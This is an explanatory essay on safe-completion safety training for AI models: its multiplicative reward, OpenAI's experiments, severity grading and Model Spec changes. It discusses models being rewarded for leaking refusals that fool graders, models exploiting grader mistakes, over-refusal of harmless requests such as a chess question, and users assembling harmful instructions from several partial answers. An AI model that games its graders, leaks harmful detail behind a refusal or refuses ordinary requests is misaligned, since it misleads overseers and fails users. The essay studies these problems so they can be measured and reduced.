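In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the response fully complies with the policy and 0 if it clearly or severely violates it. Values in between are for borderline violations of low severity. The helpfulness score, h, can be high for either of two reasons. The response may do what the user asked, or it may help indirectly, with useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

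r = h × s

The scores below are invented to show how this works for the request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and stops | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Explains the privacy problem and suggests asking for a guest password | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Declines, then describes a working way in | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The same leak, which the grader wrongly scores as safe | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

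If the reward were the sum h + s, the leak would earn 0.9 even if the grader scored its safety correctly, close to the 1.1 for a bare apology. Multiplying the scores instead gives a response no credit for helpfulness if its safety score is zero, and gives little reward for a stock refusal. Stock refusals earned the full reward in Kim, Tajwar and colleagues' early runs, where the grader scored only harm.

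The last row of the table shows that the design still depends on the grader. If the grader misses a share m of leaks and gives the rest a safety score of 0, a leak earns 0.9m on average. A model that knows only bare refusals and leaks therefore earns more by leaking if m is above 1/9, which is possible even with a fairly good grader, while a model that already knows how to give safe partial help does so only if m is above 2/3, which would take a very poor one. The guard models that Feng and colleagues tested often missed harmful responses even when no refusal had been added. OpenAI's grader is probably better, but Yuan and colleagues do not report its error rate on leaking refusals.

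Even when the grader makes no mistakes, a slightly unsafe response can earn a higher reward than a safe one. A response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 earns 0.63, compared with 0.60 for safe partial help. Adding detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety, so the formula is looser than the stated aim of strictly following the policy. A developer could set s to 0 for every violation, but training would then penalise a minor slip as heavily as a full set of instructions.

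Yuan and colleagues mention another approach, Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. Many harmless responses can offset a few harmful ones, so this doesn't guarantee that every response is safe either.

### What changed when only the safety training changed

The best evidence for the method comes from a controlled experiment in which OpenAI trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One model received refusal training, and the other received the same amount of safe-completion training. Their architecture and the rest of their training data were the same.

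The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with four responses to each. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the others covered hate, sexual content and sensitive information. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious without seeing the response. Graders labelled every response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

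Safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and changed its safety little on benign and malicious ones. This fits the idea behind the method, since a model that judges only the request has the most difficulty when the request is ambiguous. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones.

The gain on malicious prompts is smaller than it sounds. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and one with good alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point by explaining its refusal instead of just apologizing. The rating measures what OpenAI wanted to change, but a rise from 1 to 2 on a malicious request may make no difference to anyone if the user only wanted the harmful part.

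Safety got slightly worse in one important category, malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity, because the model's unsafe responses were generally milder. This is plausible, and mild failures are also what one would expect if rewarding extra detail had made some otherwise safe responses slightly unsafe, although the experiment cannot confirm this cause. Developers who care most about openly malicious users have little reason to expect the method to improve safety.

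A further test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that only appeared dangerous. The two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. This is a good result in a field where a researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. But the helpfulness score combines harmless and risky prompts, so it does not measure how many needless refusals disappeared.

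### o3 against GPT-5

OpenAI ran the same tests on o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. It was also more helpful in all three groups of prompts.

These gains are larger than those in the controlled experiment, but they are weaker evidence for the method. GPT-5 differs from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could make it safer. The result on malicious prompts especially needs another explanation, because changing only the safety training brought no overall improvement there. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, which would make the two results compatible.

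OpenAI also recruited people to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which response. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so they decided for themselves what was safe. The last column gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which reviewers found that model's response more helpful.

| Comparison | Model | Responses rated safe | More helpful |
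|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Production | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Production | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. The share of responses rated clearly unsafe, the worst rating, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. Still, reviewers considered about one in ten GPT-5 Thinking responses unsafe or borderline unsafe. OpenAI chose reviewers with a strong record in knowledge work, who are good judges of whether an answer is useful but less reliable on whether biological information would help someone make a weapon.

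OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds results for the faster GPT-5 model that answers most questions. Its main measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that contain no unsafe content, whether or not they refuse. In difficult multi-turn conversations, this model was significantly safer than GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests. OpenAI credits safe-completion training for this.

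The same model was significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and on exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual responses and judged them low in severity. Grading content did not by itself make the model more resistant to attempts to get around its safety training. On prompts of this kind about illicit acts and non-violent crime, 93.4% of the new model's responses were safe, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o.

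### How severe the remaining failures are

A yes-or-no safety label treats a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as the same failure. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model rate the harm of each response as negligible, low, moderate or high. The rating combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, so a response that could lead to moderate harm but probably won't is rated low. They did not give the model the content policy, so its ratings could conflict with the policy's priorities.

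Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to the biology prompts, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These are shares of the failures, not of all answers. The share of all answers that are seriously harmful is

share of answers that are unsafe × share of unsafe answers that are serious

Suppose o3 gave 1,000 answers and 100 were unsafe. About 43 of those would be of moderate or high severity. If GPT-5 Thinking gave 50 unsafe answers in 1,000, about seven would be that serious. But if it gave 300, about 44 would be, which is no improvement on o3 even though the percentage is lower. In OpenAI's test on biology prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 overall, and a smaller share of its unsafe answers were serious.

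The controlled pair showed a similar shift towards milder failures, so the training method probably contributed to it. For the 9,000 general prompts, the researchers also calculated severity as a share of all responses, and the pattern held. Developers should publish severity both among failures and across all responses, because training that removed many trivial failures but left the serious ones would raise the average severity of the remaining failures, even though the model had become safer.

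Rating severity takes more expertise than checking whether an answer contains a forbidden procedure. To rate a biology answer, for example, the grader has to estimate what a reader could do with it. Experts should check a sample of the ratings in the most dangerous fields, including answers that the grader considered negligible.

### Polite alternatives as a new routine

Rewarding alternatives could teach a model to produce text that only looks like an alternative. Assistants trained for too long with Constitutional AI picked up stock reassurances in this way. A safe-completion model might add the same suggestions to every refusal, whether or not they help. The helpfulness grader is supposed to prevent this, but it scores only the text and has no information about whether the user found the suggestions useful.

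*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can reduce offering safe alternatives to a format. The method adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, first towards refusal and then towards offering alternatives. To find the adjustment towards alternatives, the researchers had a model answer harmful requests in two ways. One set of answers refused in a sentence, gave a reason and suggested one safe alternative, and the other set only refused. The difference between the two sets captures a style of answer but contains little information about whether the suggestion is any good.

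Their measures are more useful than a refusal rate, however, because they check whether the alternatives are safe:

Leakage rate = unsafe alternatives / all alternatives

Safe alternatives = share of responses with an alternative × (1 − leakage rate)

If 80% of responses offer an alternative and 5% of those alternatives are unsafe, then 76% of all responses offer a safe alternative and 4% offer an unsafe one. A test that checked only for a polite refusal would count both groups as successes. Kwon and colleagues use GPT-4o to make these judgments, so its errors affect the figures, and a developer would still need a separate score for usefulness.

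The human ratings are somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's models, since reviewers who saw both kinds of response usually found the safe-completions more helpful. But the reviewers did not need the help themselves. A better test would give people a legitimate task, such as planning a licensed fireworks display, and measure whether they can finish it with the model's partial help.

### Partial answers that add up

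A user who cannot get complete instructions in one answer may be able to assemble them from several, each general enough to comply with the policy on its own. Refusal training has this problem too, but rewarding the model for helping with everything the policy allows gives the user more parts to work with.

OpenAI's evaluation only partly tests this. The graders for helpfulness and severity read the whole conversation but are instructed to score the last response. A careful grader might detect that the last response completes a procedure, but it might also give each of ten small additions a low severity rating. A grader that reads only one conversation cannot detect a user who spreads the questions over several.

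A developer can test for harm that accumulates across responses by grading the conversation as a whole. The grader collects everything the model has provided and judges whether, taken together, it would materially help someone do harm. The difference between that result and the worst score for any single response shows how much of the harm comes from accumulation. To detect accumulation across a user's separate conversations, the developer has to monitor accounts, and training cannot replace that monitoring.

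Another reason for caution is that OpenAI wrote the policy, selected the prompts, built the graders and trained the models. If the graders used for training and testing make the same mistakes, a model could learn to exploit those mistakes and still pass the test. Checks by the human reviewers and the severity grader, both done without the policy, reduce this risk but don't remove it. Outside researchers also cannot easily repeat an experiment on private ChatGPT conversations. The controlled comparison is good evidence that the method works for OpenAI's models, but weaker evidence that another developer with a less accurate grader would get the same result.

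### Telling a grader to ignore posture

Some newer instructions for graders address refusals that still leak harmful content. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that compare two responses and explain which is better. Their safety criteria, published in October 2026, tell the grader to judge by "what each response actually delivers to the user, not by its posture". Under these criteria, an apology or a disclaimer is not evidence of safety. Refusing a harmless request that only sounds alarming is a real failure, and a refusal that still provides harmful methods is worse than one that provides none.

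The researchers first trained separate specialist models for safety, mathematics and code. The safety specialist had these criteria in its prompt while it assessed each token of the final grader's judgments. The final grader, a new model, learned to imitate those assessments without having the criteria in its own prompt.

In one example, a user asks for the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess. One response refuses and recommends sportsmanship, and the other gives brief advice on strategy. A reward model trained in the ordinary way on all three subjects preferred the refusal because of the question's supposed "negative intent". Training a chatbot with that preference would teach it to refuse a harmless question. The new model preferred the advice.

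The measured results are more mixed. For a DeepSeek model, the method raised average accuracy on four safety tests from 59.9% to 78.6%, compared with 75.2% for ordinary mixed training. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.1% on one safety test but lowered it from 78.4% to 73.9% on another. The method changed more than the instructions, so the comparison with mixed training cannot show how much the criteria contributed.

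Su and colleagues also found that training on other subjects can make a grader worse at judging safety. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on a safety test fell from 71.9% to 68.9% after training only on mathematics, and to 68.0% after training only on code. A developer who uses one model to score both helpfulness and safety should therefore retest its safety judgments whenever its other training changes. All of these graders have about 7 billion parameters. The tests measure agreement with labelled preferences and do not isolate leaking refusals, so a developer who adopts similar instructions still has to test them on such responses.

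### What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has moved in the same direction as its training. The October 2025 version includes the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI classifies the bare reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation. The approved reply opens with the same sentence, then offers help with appealing the insurer's decision or contacting the hospital's billing department. It refuses to help with the forgery but still addresses the user's legitimate goal.

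For dual-use information, that version calls for neutral facts without step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the risk. For example, a model may explain in general terms what methamphetamine is but may not give a precise recipe, even in answer to a historical question. A grader can therefore check the response for specific kinds of content.

Under the rules, rewording a request can still sometimes change the answer. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should describe common shoplifting methods to a shop owner who wants to prevent theft. OpenAI concedes that this is not ideal, because a thief could ask the shop owner's question. It accepts the risk as human misuse, which it can address by acting against the user's account. The approved answer also leaves out detailed instructions, which limits what a thief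 could get by rewording the request.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, including minimising harm. This means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The company also retired most of its detailed rules on style. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

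These changes probably matter less for refusals than the new structure suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in practice, with the red lines unchanged. He also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little guidance on hard cases. This is a serious weakness for safe-completion training, because the dual-use requests where partial help matters most are hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the document is evidence of the company's intentions rather than its models' behaviour.

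Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise treats unhelpfulness as a drawback instead of a safe default. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The company had also moved away from rewarding refusals as such. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful. Safety reporting has changed less consistently, and OpenAI still uses a refusal rate as its main measure of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to cyberattack requests.

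### When a hard refusal is the right target

A hard refusal is still the right response to some requests. The clearest case is when a user states an intention to harm someone, since even general information could then help. In the 2025 Model Spec, the approved response to a request for help producing more of a dangerous pathogen is a one-sentence refusal, and OpenAI comments that a hard refusal suits malicious intent. Some content is also unacceptable in any amount. For instance, the model must always refuse to produce sexual content involving minors, even when the user supplies the text and asks only for changes.

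A developer may also prefer hard refusals where nobody can reliably judge whether a partial answer is safe. In a specialised area of virology, a grader might not recognise which detail an attacker lacks. Withholding the whole answer denies legitimate researchers some help, but it doesn't require the grader to decide which details are safe to share. The developer can replace some of these refusals with partial help as graders improve or as it verifies who its users are.

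The safe-completion reward does not automatically favour such refusals. With the scores used above, a bare apology gets 0.1 and a refusal with safe alternatives gets 0.6, so training would push the model to add suggestions even where the developer wants none. The developer can correct this by giving a safety score of 0 to any response to these requests that goes beyond a short refusal. The apology still gets only 0.1, but an algorithm such as GRPO compares responses to the same request, so it reinforces the apology when every other response gets 0.
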